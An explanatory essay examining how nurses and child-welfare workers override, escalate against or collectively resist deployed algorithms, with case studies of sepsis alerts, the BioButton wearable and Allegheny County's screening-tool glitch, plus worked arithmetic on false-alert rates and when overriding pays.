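# Frontline Professional Pushback as Informal Oversight of Deployed AI

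## What frontline pushback is

Frontline professional pushback is resistance by nurses, teachers, caseworkers and similar staff to algorithms their institutions already use. It ranges from a nurse declining to act on a single alert to lawsuits and strikes. It can work as a safety check, because the person at the bedside or on the hotline is often the last who can stop a wrong output from affecting a patient or a family. It can also delay tools that would have helped, and how often it does each is an open question.

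### A refusal in Nevada

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to put her in a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. When Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that her kidneys were failing and that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding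 volume.

An earlier account ends differently. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), which carries Associated Press reporting, says the physician's intervention led to a slow infusion of fluids and does not mention dopamine. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case, so the details seem to rest on Hart's memory. Both accounts include a dialysis patient, an instruction to follow protocol, Hart's objection and a physician who settled the matter.

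Hart knew something about the patient that changed the risk of the treatment. The protocol called for fluids on the strength of the alert. And Hart had no authority to substitute another treatment; he could only decline to carry out the one in front of him. Federal quality rules in the United States draw a similar line. Medicare's sepsis measure, on which hospitals report, expects 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight for patients with sepsis and low blood pressure, which is about two litres for a 70-kilogram adult. Since January 2022, according to ACDIS's *SEP-1 adapts to volume concerns*, from an association of clinical documentation specialists, the measure has accepted a smaller volume if a physician, advanced practice nurse or physician assistant documents the reason. Quality Reporting Center's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2024), a question-and-answer document for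 hospitals, applies this to kidney failure and sets no minimum volume, but the clinician has to name the smaller volume and order it. A note reading "no fluids due to volume overload" fails. An ordinary registered nurse cannot invoke the exception at all. (Neither account dates Hart's shift, so it may predate the change.)

It is less clear than the story suggests that the fluids would have hurt the woman. The best support for Hart comes from a large US trial that randomised patients with sepsis and low blood pressure to more fluid or less. Jorda, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease*, analysed the trial's 89 patients on chronic dialysis. In the group that got more fluid, 46.7% died before they could go home, compared with 20.5% in the group that got less. The gap is big, but it comes from a small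 subgroup chosen after the fact, and Jorda and colleagues call their analysis hypothesis-generating. Every patient had also received at least a litre before randomisation, whereas Hart was arguing about whether to start fluids.

Other evidence weighs against Hart's worry. *Care of the chronic dialysis patient in the intensive care unit*, a review, cites several retrospective studies in which fluid strategy made no difference to dialysis patients' intubation rates, hospital stays or deaths. Another review, *The Physiology, Pathophysiology, and Clinical Implications of Fluid Resuscitation*, reports that after the full guideline dose, patients with kidney failure generally had no more complications than other patients. The physician's decision is decent evidence that Hart's concern was reasonable, but it does not show that he prevented a death. The alert may even have been correct. Neither account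 reports whether the woman had sepsis, and Hart disputed the treatment that the protocol attached to the alert.

### Who pushes back, and against what

A *practitioner*, such as Hart, is a trained worker who deals directly with patients, pupils, clients or cases and has professional duties to them. *Deployed AI* is any algorithm or model already in use on real cases, from a simple statistical score to a language model. Most of the systems that practitioners object to are *decision-support tools*, which produce recommendations, scores or alerts while a person formally makes the decision.

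"Formally" is an important qualification there. In Henderson the software only put a flag on a screen, but the protocol turned the flag into an order, so Hart had little left to decide. Other institutions apply pressure by degrees. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers choose which reports of maltreatment to investigate. A model gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For most reports the worker can ignore the score, but if the predicted risk that a child will be placed outside the home reaches 18, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave the report uninvestigated.

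### Override, escalation and collective refusal

An *override* is acting against the tool's output in one case. Hart's refusal began one, and the physician's order completed it. An override can change what happens to a patient within minutes, but it leaves the system unchanged. The next dialysis patient to arrive in Henderson with low blood pressure could have triggered the same alert and protocol, perhaps with no physician in earshot. Unless somebody logs the reason, the people who run the tool may never learn about the override.

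*Escalation* is reporting a suspected fault to someone with power over the system. Hart's argument with the charge nurse doesn't qualify, because it concerned one patient's care. A clearer case comes from UC Davis Health in California, which introduced the BioButton on a bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. The device is a sensor worn on the chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Before the rollout, Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, used a clause in the union's contract to request a formal discussion with hospital leaders. Nurses wanted to know how the device would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to its alerts. By Beebe's account in Scientific American, the leaders had few clear answers.

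The hospital dropped the device after about a year. Escalating a complaint can lead to a change like this, which affects every patient at once, but only if the people who receive the complaint act on it. It is also hard to tell whether the complaint caused the change. UC Davis Health says the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors, which is consistent with the nurses' doubts but doesn't show that their questions had any effect.

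*Collective refusal* is organised resistance to a system through protest, strike, bargaining, lawsuit or professional boycott. According to Euronews, National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, had helped organise more than 20 demonstrations at hospitals by March 2025. The union wanted a say in how hospitals use AI and protection from discipline for nurses who disregard automated advice. Collective refusal can influence contract terms and purchasing decisions that a lone nurse cannot, but it does not help patients who are being treated now.

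Pushback also comes mixed with other demands. When 15,000 New York nurses went on strike in January 2026, they wanted safer staffing and workplace protections; their union had already complained to the City Council that hospitals were spending on AI while wards were short of staff. A strike like that is weak evidence about whether any particular tool works. Some of the objections behind collective action are not about accuracy, so more accurate alerts would not resolve them. Michelle Mahon of National Nurses United, for example, argues that the purpose of deploying AI is to de-skill and replace caregivers.

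### What practitioners can and cannot see

Institutions have no standing duty to invite or respond to any of these acts. In formal oversight, by contrast, someone has a mandate to check the tool. Developers and buyers test it on past or trial cases before deployment. Auditors examine a large body of its outputs, engineers monitor its inputs and error rates while it runs, and regulators set conditions for selling or using it.

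These checks have data and authority that a ward nurse lacks, but they also have gaps. In Scientific American, Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, compares medical AI with drugs and wonders why no system catches bad algorithms before deployment. Drugs have a single gatekeeper, while hospitals often have to validate AI tools on their own. Many US hospitals adopted a sepsis model from the health-records company Epic, and later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than advertised. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model, and that a second version performs better.

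Practitioners can notice some of what is missed, partly because much of what they know never enters the record. Obermeyer gives the examples of how patients answer questions and how they walk. The Allegheny call worker hears the allegation itself, while the model works from administrative data. Some evidence suggests that nurses' unease can be an early sign that a patient is at risk. Casey (2025), in *How AI Uses Nurses' Expertise to Detect Patient Deterioration Earlier in Hospitals*, describes a warning system that identifies at-risk patients from patterns in how nurses document their care. Software is also weak on novel cases. *Street-Level Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of a content-moderation model that misclassifies, with high confidence, a slur absent from its training data. A human moderator can stop and work out what the policy was for.

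Practitioners also encounter failures sooner. Hospital leaders told the UC Davis nurses that the BioButton could help detect haemorrhagic strokes, bleeds in the brain to which their patients were especially prone. Beebe replied that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come late in such a stroke. The earlier signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty rousing the patient. The device measured none of these, which was clear without a dataset. In Allegheny, a fault in the live database queries fed the model zeros in place of real values, so some families received wrong scores. The fault was found only some time after deployment. Call workers could look up the families' histories themselves, so they might have noticed that a score didn't fit a family's history before any engineer investigated.

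Their view is narrow, though. A nurse cannot tell from one ward whether the same alert misfires at other hospitals. Base rates, meaning how common the condition is among everyone the tool watches, are hard to judge from the floor too. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives. That sounds damning. But suppose that one monitored patient in fifty is really deteriorating. An alert that is right half the time then picks out patients 25 times better than chance, and the question becomes whether the extra checks cost more than they save. (Kaiser says it tests its monitoring tools rigorously.)

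Long-run outcomes are even harder for frontline staff to see. The trial behind the dialysis figures assessed 12,276 patients at 60 centres but included only 89 people on dialysis, so no emergency nurse could settle the fluids question from experience. Staff can also miss unequal treatment of groups, because a difference between averages does not show up in any single patient. Obermeyer found racial bias of this kind in algorithms used in patient care.

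### Discretion, exit and voice

Resistance of this kind is much older than AI. In *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1969) used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal constantly with citizens, work with some independence and can greatly affect people's lives. His main examples were teachers, police officers and lower-court judges. His later book, *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), argues that managers cannot remove discretion from such jobs, because the situations are too varied for instructions and the work calls for a response to the person. Together, the workers' decisions become the policy. Lipsky's cases show workers using discretion both to protect clients from bad rules and to protect bad habits from good rules. Veterans Administration hospitals could not treat outpatients, so doctors got round the rule by listing them as awaiting admission.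 In Boston, housing staff defeated a racial integration plan by stretching the exceptions and steering flats towards the tenants they had always favoured, including elderly poor whites.

Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, asked what people do when an organisation fails them. They can leave (*exit*) or speak up to try to repair it (*voice*), and loyalty inclines them to stay and speak. Exit can ruin voice because, if those who care most about quality leave first, as when parents pull their children out of a failing public school, the organisation loses its best critics. Escalation and collective refusal are plainly voice. A silent override is partly exit, since the practitioner stays in the job but abandons the tool. That may be good for the patient, but if the most careful nurses on a ward all quietly work around a bad alert, the people who could fix it don't hear about the problem.

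### Two opposite errors

Practitioners can trust a tool too much or too little. *Automation bias* is following a tool's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into errors of commission, where someone acts on a bad recommendation, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If fluids were the wrong treatment in Henderson, following the charge nurse's instruction would have been an error of commission. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a tool's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment, often after seeing the tool make a mistake.

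Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as reading cockpit instruments or identifying disease, where a right answer exists and a person could in principle find it. They have mostly studied algorithm aversion in forecasting, such as predicting who will be rearrested, where every method makes mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the type of task as a clue to which error will dominate. If so, people should defer too much to a sepsis alert and too little to a child-welfare score, though the pattern may partly reflect what researchers chose to study. Time pressure and complex tasks may also increase over-reliance. Watching a system repeat the same mistake reduces reliance, but giving people some control over the output can counter that effect. A rushed ward with a noisy alarm could therefore produce both errors.

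Call workers sometimes set a score aside even if they don't think it is wrong. The Allegheny model estimates risk, but workers also have to consider recent investigations, available resources and what the caller said. A worker can reasonably accept a high score and still screen out the call because an investigator has just visited the family.

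## How to tell a caught failure from a delay

When a nurse dismisses an alert or a call worker sets a score aside, the people who run the tool see an output that nobody acted on. The dismissal may have spared a patient or family the consequences of a wrong output, or it may have delayed help by overriding a correct one. Accounts of pushback often leave out the facts needed to tell which happened, so it helps to decide beforehand what would count as a success.

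A *catch* is an objection that identified a real failure before other checks did and led to a correction. To qualify, an objection has to pass four tests:

1. Evidence from someone other than the objector shows that the tool failed.
2. The practitioner noticed the failure before developers, auditors or other monitors did.
3. The objection pointed at the fault that was really there.
4. Someone corrected something as a result.

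### The four tests in use

Neither account of Hart's refusal in Nevada reports whether his patient had sepsis, so there is no independent evidence that the alert was wrong. Such evidence can be simple. Sears, Coughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, reviewed a rule-based sepsis alert in the intensive care unit of a Michigan children's hospital. One chart contained a heart rate of 531 beats per minute, which a respiratory therapist had confirmed during chest physiotherapy. A nurse who rejected an alert based on that number could prove her point from the chart. Routine care such as chest physiotherapy set off 12% to 15% of the unit's alerts.

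Timing is harder to establish. In National Nurses United's magazine (2024), Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse and union representative, said the sepsis alerts in her hospital's Epic software flagged patients who were very unlikely to have sepsis and missed patients she was already treating as emergencies. Outside evaluations of Epic's first sepsis model broadly support her account, but researchers had been publishing them since 2021. Going by the published record, then, Beebe confirmed a known problem. She may well have complained years earlier, and a dated report of the complaint would show that.

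An objection also has to be specific, since "the score is unreliable" will eventually be true of almost any tool. In Allegheny County, a software fault fed zeros into the child-welfare model. A call worker who said only that the scores felt harsh would not have caught the fault, but one who reported that a score did not reflect a family's long record would have come close.

The correction can be small. An override may change only one treatment, but an escalation should change the tool or its use, such as through a new threshold or a pause like the one Michigan's university hospital imposed on Epic's first model in 2020. By this definition, a nurse who is right but ignored has not made a catch. The institution is at fault in such cases, and it is useful to count them separately.

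### Mistaken, unresolved and values objections

A *mistaken objection* is an objection to a tool or output that was working at least as well as what staff would have done without it. A tool can be wrong most of the time and still improve on what staff would do alone, and some warning tools do reduce deaths. An objection can be mistaken even if the nurse reasoned well, because she can have good grounds for dismissing an alert that turns out to be correct.

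Many objections are *unresolved*, meaning the evidence doesn't settle them either way. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why nurses are protesting AI*, Michelle Gutierrez Vo, a president of the California Nurses Association, worries that a patient chatbot at Kaiser Permanente might not understand someone describing a heart attack and might direct them to the pharmacy. Kaiser could test this prediction with scripted conversations. Until somebody does, the objection counts as neither a catch nor a mistake.

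A *values objection* concerns what a system is for or how it treats people, and it can hold even if the system is accurate. National Nurses United asserts a patient's right to in-person care from a licensed professional, and no error rate bears on that. The same goes for Michelle Mahon's complaint that hospitals use AI to replace caregivers. (According to KFF Health News' *Forget Ringing the Button for the Nurse*, officials at Houston Methodist, which monitors patients with a wearable sensor, say they haven't changed nurse staffing because of it.)

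Practitioners often raise both kinds at once, and separating them takes some care. Deb Quinto Capistrano, a Kaiser nurse, told the union's magazine that Epic's software for estimating staffing needs gives her credit for teaching patients only when a discharge is under way. The magazine includes this in a broader complaint that software undervalues nursing, but it is also a factual claim that an engineer could check in an afternoon.

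Hospitals can get this wrong too. In April 2024, when Beebe complained that a vital-signs monitoring tool often gave false alarms, a UC Davis spokesperson called the complaint "fear-mongering" and said the technology would not take jobs. The reply largely addressed employment rather than the errors Beebe had described. Blum, in *California nurses protest 'untested' AI as it proliferates in health care*, comments that if hospitals treated nurses' concerns this way, it is unsurprising that the nurses organised a protest.

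### Right 87% of the time

Objections about accuracy need numbers, and the usual ones are easy to misread. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that a tool flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. But a nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is to be right. That is the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is.

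Epic released its second sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025 the company counted 731 hospitals using it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and triggers an alert when the score passes a threshold that the hospital chooses. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases, which means the 60% sensitivity is not a finding.

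At the University of Michigan, specificity at that threshold was 83%, and 4.1% of encounters involved sepsis. Out of 1,000 encounters, 41 would involve sepsis and 959 would not. The model would flag 60% of the 41, or about 25, and miss about 16. It would also wrongly flag 17% of the 959, or about 163. Of the roughly 188 alerts, about 13% would be correct.

A nurse who dismisses every alert without looking at the patient would be right 87% of the time, but she would also dismiss all 25 correct warnings. The 87% is the model's false-alert rate and doesn't measure her judgment. A hospital that evaluates overrides by the share that were correct would still rate her highly.

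### When an override pays

What matters is how much the false alerts cost and how much the true ones are worth. Call the chance that an output is right *p*. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a right output and *C* the cost of acting on a wrong one. Acting gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so overriding is the better choice when

(1 − *p*) × *C* > *p* × *B*.

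Overriding makes sense when the chance that the output is wrong (1 − *p*) times the loss from acting on a wrong output (*C*) exceeds the chance that it is right (*p*) times the benefit of acting on a right one (*B*). This is true when *B*/*C* is smaller than (1 − *p*)/*p*, the number of false alerts per true one.

At Michigan that number is 163 divided by 24.6, or about 6.6. Dismissing every alert is better only if losing a warning does less harm than about 6.6 false work-ups. E. C. Mitchell, the Kaiser intensive care nurse, told the union's magazine that he could spend close to an hour following up false alerts from his hospital's system. If the only harm from a false sepsis alert were an hour of a nurse's time, ignoring the Michigan alerts would make sense only if an early warning of sepsis were worth less than six or seven of those hours. Most people would say it is worth more. But unnecessary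 antibiotics and neglect of sicker patients would raise *C* and make the answer less obvious.

The rule is a version of a standard method for judging medical tests, which uses the risk at which a person would act to work out how much worse they consider one harm than another. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. At 20% the odds are one to four, so he must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

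*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* compares a tool with the crude policies of intervening for nobody or for everybody. Working up all 1,000 Michigan patients would find the 16 sepsis cases that the model misses, but it would add 796 false work-ups, or about 49 for each extra case. If a warning is worth between roughly 7 and 49 false work-ups, following the alerts is better than either crude policy. Staff would do better to ignore the model if a warning is worth less than that, and to check everyone if it is worth more.

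Real nurses do neither. Suppose a selective nurse checks each flagged patient and dismisses half of the false alerts and a tenth of the true ones. She avoids about 82 pointless work-ups and loses about 2.5 warnings, so her overrides do more good than harm as long as a warning is worth less than about 33 work-ups. About 97% of her overrides are correct, which doesn't look very different from the 87% for a nurse who dismisses everything. But if a warning is worth 20 work-ups, the nurse who dismisses everything does net harm equal to about 330 work-ups per 1,000 encounters, while the selective nurse saves about 32.

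Practitioners may be less discerning than that. One study in the review *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments* compared an electronic alert alone with the same alert after an attending physician had confirmed it. Confirmation raised specificity from 78.0% to 97.6% but cut sensitivity from 33.3% to 10.7%. The physicians dismissed nearly nine in ten false alerts, along with about two-thirds of the true ones. Applying those rates to the Michigan numbers gives a break-even of about 9, not much better than dismissing every alert. The study had only 84 patients, all aged 70 or over, so the exact figure means little. But the study does show that a person can filter out most false alarms and still add hardly any value.

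The rule also helps with cases like Hart's. The dialysis catheter lowered the expected benefit of the treatment attached to the alert without making sepsis less likely, and a lower benefit can justify an override just as well as a lower chance of sepsis. Hospitals have some control over *C*. If an alert asks only for a quick look at the patient, *C* is a few minutes and dismissing the alert is rarely worthwhile, but if it leads straight to fluids and antibiotics, *C* is much larger.

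*B* is the least certain part. It includes only what the alert adds to what staff would have done anyway. In the Michigan children's unit, 82% of the doctors and nurse practitioners Sears and colleagues surveyed said the bedside meeting prompted by an alert usually came after the team had recognised sepsis and begun treatment. Dismissing a late alert does little harm, although 44% said the meetings led to changes in care. For Epic's second model, Wong and colleagues found that correct alerts at Michigan came a median of 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or cultures. Those alerts were very useful if staff would have used the extra time.

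Dismissing one alert can also silence later ones. In the children's unit, a negative assessment by the nurse locked the alert for six hours. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) simulated an eight-hour mute on Epic's second model at the Tufts hospitals in Massachusetts. They measured accuracy as the chance that the model scores a patient who is about to develop sepsis above one who is not, so guessing would score 0.5. Muting reduced accuracy from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later ones that came closer to the onset of sepsis. This result is in tension with Wong and colleagues' recommendation to reduce the burden of alerts by muting them.

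### Which error rate?

The break-even of 6.6 applies to one way of counting at Michigan, which had the weakest results of the four sites. At the other three, 20% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis, so the break-even for dismissing every alert is about 3 to 4. The second model did better than the first at every site. The first model's positive predictive value was 7% to 14%. On the same coin-toss measure, counted once per encounter, the first model scored 0.65 to 0.84 and the second 0.82 to 0.92. A nurse who learned to distrust the first model had good reason to, but some of her habits may now be out of date.

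Counting individual predictions instead of patients makes the model look much worse. If a patient's score crosses the threshold repeatedly during a stay, counting by patient gives one flag, but staff may have to deal with many. Tuttle and colleagues found 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted by hospitalisation, and 24 when they counted each prediction and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

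| Site and unit counted | Positive predictive value | False alerts per true alert | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, per encounter | 26% | 3 | Wong and colleagues |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland), per encounter | 20% | 4 | Wong and colleagues |
| Michigan, per encounter | 13% | 6.6 | Wong and colleagues |
| Michigan, per prediction, sepsis within 4 hours | 1–2% | 68 | Wong and colleagues |
| Tufts, per hospitalisation | 14.5% | 6 | Tuttle and colleagues |
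| Tufts, per prediction, sepsis within 8 hours | 4% | 24 | Tuttle and colleagues |

A nurse who says nearly all the alerts are false and a manager who says one in seven is right can both be describing the same system correctly. The nurse's count is closer to her actual workload, but it overstates that workload if one bedside visit deals with several alerts or if the hospital mutes repeats.

Whether a sepsis alert counts as wrong also depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second Epic model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores. Sepsis was present in 5,832 encounters under the definition researchers mostly use, but in only 2,366 under one based on Medicare's quality measure. At thresholds meant to balance missed cases against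 false alarms, the model's positive predictive value was 11.4% under the research definition and 6.8% under the Medicare-based one. Anyone who uses such figures as independent evidence that an alert was wrong has to say which definition they mean.

### The BioButton pilot

UC Davis Health's trial of the BioButton, the chest-worn sensor, is a harder case because the nurse and the hospital agree on how it ended but give different reasons. In November 2023 the hospital and the maker, BioIntelliSense, announced a "transformational" programme in which the device would take up to 1,440 sets of readings per patient per day. Beebe, the nurse, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that she often followed them up and found nothing. She said the hospital stopped because nurses were noticing trouble much faster than the device in the patients who were really sick. The hospital, which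 ran the device alongside its existing monitors, said it stopped because the device had no clear advantage over them.

These explanations are compatible because in both, the device added little to what the unit already had. But Beebe compares it with nurses, and the hospital compares it with other equipment.

The hospital's statement is independent evidence in Beebe's favor, but it gives no figures. *A Retrospective Observational Study of Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* (Weller, Mault and colleagues, 2024), which BioIntelliSense's chief executive co-wrote, reports figures for two other hospitals, one in Texas and one in Oklahoma. The BioButton gave an alert in the 24 hours before 73% of deteriorations in Texas and 66% in Oklahoma. It also gave one on 34% and 28% of uneventful patient-days, so alerts were a little more than twice as common before a deterioration. Because deteriorations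 were rare, for every deterioration preceded by an alert, there were about 60 uneventful patient-days with one in Texas and nearly 100 in Oklahoma.

That fits Beebe's experience of alarms that led nowhere. Most of the deteriorations without an alert involved low blood oxygen or low blood pressure, which the device does not measure. This resembles her point about strokes. But Weller and colleagues also report 114 cases in Texas in which an alert led to a new or changed order or diagnosis, so some of the "false" alerts were evidently useful.

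The device may also have performed worse because of how UC Davis used it. *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System*, by Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, describes how Houston Methodist deployed the BioButton across about 2,700 beds and kept it. A central team filtered out about half of the alerts before they reached the ward. The hospitals also revised the thresholds for heart and breathing rate and stopped alerting on temperature alone. A nurse at UC Davis could have been right about the alerts she received, and the device could still have been worth having with a better setup.

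However, it is not clear that Houston's patients benefited. *Implementation of Remote Patient Monitoring and Earlier CERT Activation* (Narcisse, Ishaq and colleagues, 2025) compared patients who went to intensive care there following an emergency call, before and after the device was introduced. Deaths in intensive care fell from 11.6% to 8.4%, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.084). The hospital had introduced other changes at the same time, including rounds to look for high-risk patients. The death rate in intensive care would also fall if staff began sending milder cases there, even if no lives were saved.

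Beebe's case is strong on timing because she requested a formal discussion before the rollout. But the hospital was testing the device alongside its existing monitors and could have reached the same conclusion without her. Her point about stroke signs was precise, but she only raised a question about body types, and neither side says how it was resolved. As for correction, the hospital dropped the device, but no public evidence connects that decision to the nurses.

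So the pilot is an unresolved case, even though Beebe was probably right that the alerts added little on her unit. Minutes of the decision would help resolve it, as would a log of when the device, the older monitors and the nurses each first detected a deterioration. The "fear-mongering" remark is weaker evidence about the pilot than it seems, because Becker's Hospital Review doesn't name the tool and the spokesperson said it had been in place since May 2022, about 18 months before the BioButton programme began.

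### Why successes are easier to find than mistakes

Case evidence is skewed toward nurses who refused an instruction and seem to have been right, because those are the stories people tell and reporters print. A nurse who dismisses a correct alert may never learn that it was correct, and if the patient gets worse, colleagues will probably blame the infection. Failures that nobody objects to are just as hard to find, because the chart shows only that staff followed the protocol.

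This makes it impossible to calculate a success rate from stories. Suppose nurses at one hospital raise ten objections and nurses at another raise ninety, and nine are right at each. If only the correct objections become stories, each hospital produces nine. A reader of those stories could not tell that the first hospital has excellent informal oversight while the second has a serious problem with needless resistance.

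Logging overrides only partly solves the problem. In the Michigan children's unit, nurses had to complete a short assessment after each alert. They completed 503 in the first three-month period that Sears and colleagues studied, and 92% were negative. In the same months a year later, 98% of 532 assessments were negative. Those percentages could equally have come from careful nurses facing a noisy alert or tired nurses clicking through a form. Telling the difference requires following the patients whose alerts were dismissed to see who had sepsis.

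Even then, the outcome data can be biased in favor of the person who dismissed the alert. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If a nurse dismissed a correct alert and nobody ever treated the patient for infection, the database would record no sepsis and her dismissal would look right. The bias can also favor the alert, since an alert that prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics helps create the label that counts it as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model went into use, which suggests that this second effect was small. Running a model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did, prevents alerts from influencing treatment, but it also leaves clinicians with no alerts to override.

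Supporters of the tools also select their cases. Weller and colleagues illustrate the BioButton's potential with three patients, and in all three the device picked up something that bedside checks missed or found hours later. Houston Methodist taught its staff with "good catch" stories about successful early interventions. A nurse can't tell from these stories how often an alert sent a colleague to a patient who was fine.

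## Overriding a single output

To find out whether practitioners override the right cases, researchers need a set of outputs they know to be wrong and a record of what staff did with them. It would be unethical to feed false risk scores to a child-welfare hotline as an experiment, but a software fault in Allegheny County produced false scores by accident when it fed zeros into the county's model.

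### The Allegheny glitch

The county launched its screening tool in August 2016. Call workers and their supervisors either *screen in* a report, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. In the first version of the tool, one model estimated the chance that a judge would place the child outside the home if the county investigated, and another estimated the chance that someone would report the child again if it did not. Workers saw the highest score that either model gave any child on the report. If the placement score reached 18, the tool also showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to screen out the report.

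Because of the glitch, the model could score a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores from stored data, which gave them both the score each worker saw and the score the worker should have seen. They left out reports without a score, reports the law required the county to investigate, and reports about families already under investigation. The remaining 11,802 referrals covered 27,575 records of individual children. Most displayed scores were correct or close to it, so the findings depend on the minority that were further off.

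Workers treated reports with the same displayed score differently depending on whether the score was correct, so they were not simply following the screen. They screened in 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Because the 66% includes the mistaken labels, the gap between correct and mistaken labels is slightly wider than nine points. The difference was larger for scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. When a report should have carried the mandatory label, they screened it in about equally often whatever score they saw, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

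Workers did less well with scores that were too high, showing no comparably clear tendency to screen these reports out except in the top band. One possible reason is that workers can easily spot a missing history when the file contains earlier reports that the score doesn't seem to reflect. Nothing in a file stands out in the same way when a score is a few points too high.

The investigators' decisions suggest that the workers picked up real differences between families. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), investigators had no access to the scores. Among the investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were underestimated, but only 15% of the others. This evidence isn't fully independent, though, because a long history could influence an investigator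 just as it influenced the worker and the model.

### The limits of the benchmark

The study measures workers against the corrected score, which is a forecast and can be wrong about a particular child. The county says the placement model scored 0.70 at launch on the same measure as the sepsis models, where guessing would score 0.5, so a worker who disagreed with a corrected score could easily have been right. Also, a court decides placement, so the model predicts what the child-welfare system will do, which is related to harm but not the same thing.

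The recalculation may also make the workers look more perceptive than they were. Information about a family changes as a case develops, and the person listed as the perpetrator may change too. If a worker screened in a report and the investigation then added damaging details to the file, the recalculated score could rise and appear to confirm her judgment. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores much less than the zeros did.

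Before the launch, workers screened in 58% of the reports that would have earned a mandatory label. Afterwards they screened in 71%, although the overall rate stayed at around 45%. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool. But if the label itself had caused it, the rate for reports that lost their label to the glitch should have stayed closer to 58%, and it did not. Perhaps workers learned from the tool which kinds of family it rated as high-risk and then recognised such families without its help, or perhaps something else changed in 2016.

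These overrides protected some families from wrong scores, but none exposed the glitch, and the tool kept producing wrong scores. In a survey in early 2017, nearly three-quarters of workers said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did. They responded by telling a supervisor, checking the data or contacting technology staff. But De-Arteaga and colleagues don't say who eventually found the glitch, and no published evidence connects its repair to a worker's complaint.

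### Overriding scores that were correct

Workers often overrode scores when the tool was working as intended, and the glitch study provides little evidence on whether they should have. Over the two years to November 2018, staff screened in only 61% of the reports with a mandatory label, even though supervisors had to justify each override in writing.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services suggests that staff overrode the scores because many of the children were older and the allegations did not feel like abuse or neglect. The model scored these children highly because of their long histories with the county. Hospital records give the model some support, since 0.65% of children with the top placement score had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of those with the lowest score.

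These overrides may therefore have been the right decisions even if they were based on a mistaken judgment of risk. A 15-year-old who is likely to hurt himself needs help, but a child-protection investigator may not be the person to provide it. The county similarly says it should look for ways to direct such teenagers to other services.

Workers' unaided judgment was not a high standard either. Before the tool existed, workers screened out one in four of the children it would have placed in the highest risk group. Nine in ten of these screened-out children were reported again within two years. A new report doesn't prove the first decision was wrong, but a rate that high suggests workers were missing some families who needed attention.

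Caseworkers elsewhere seem to use such scores similarly. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. Caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context. They rarely changed their decisions to fit the score, but they showed no principled opposition to the tool. Their explanations are plausible, but people can find context to support a decision they have already made, so the transcripts can't show that the context improved the decisions.

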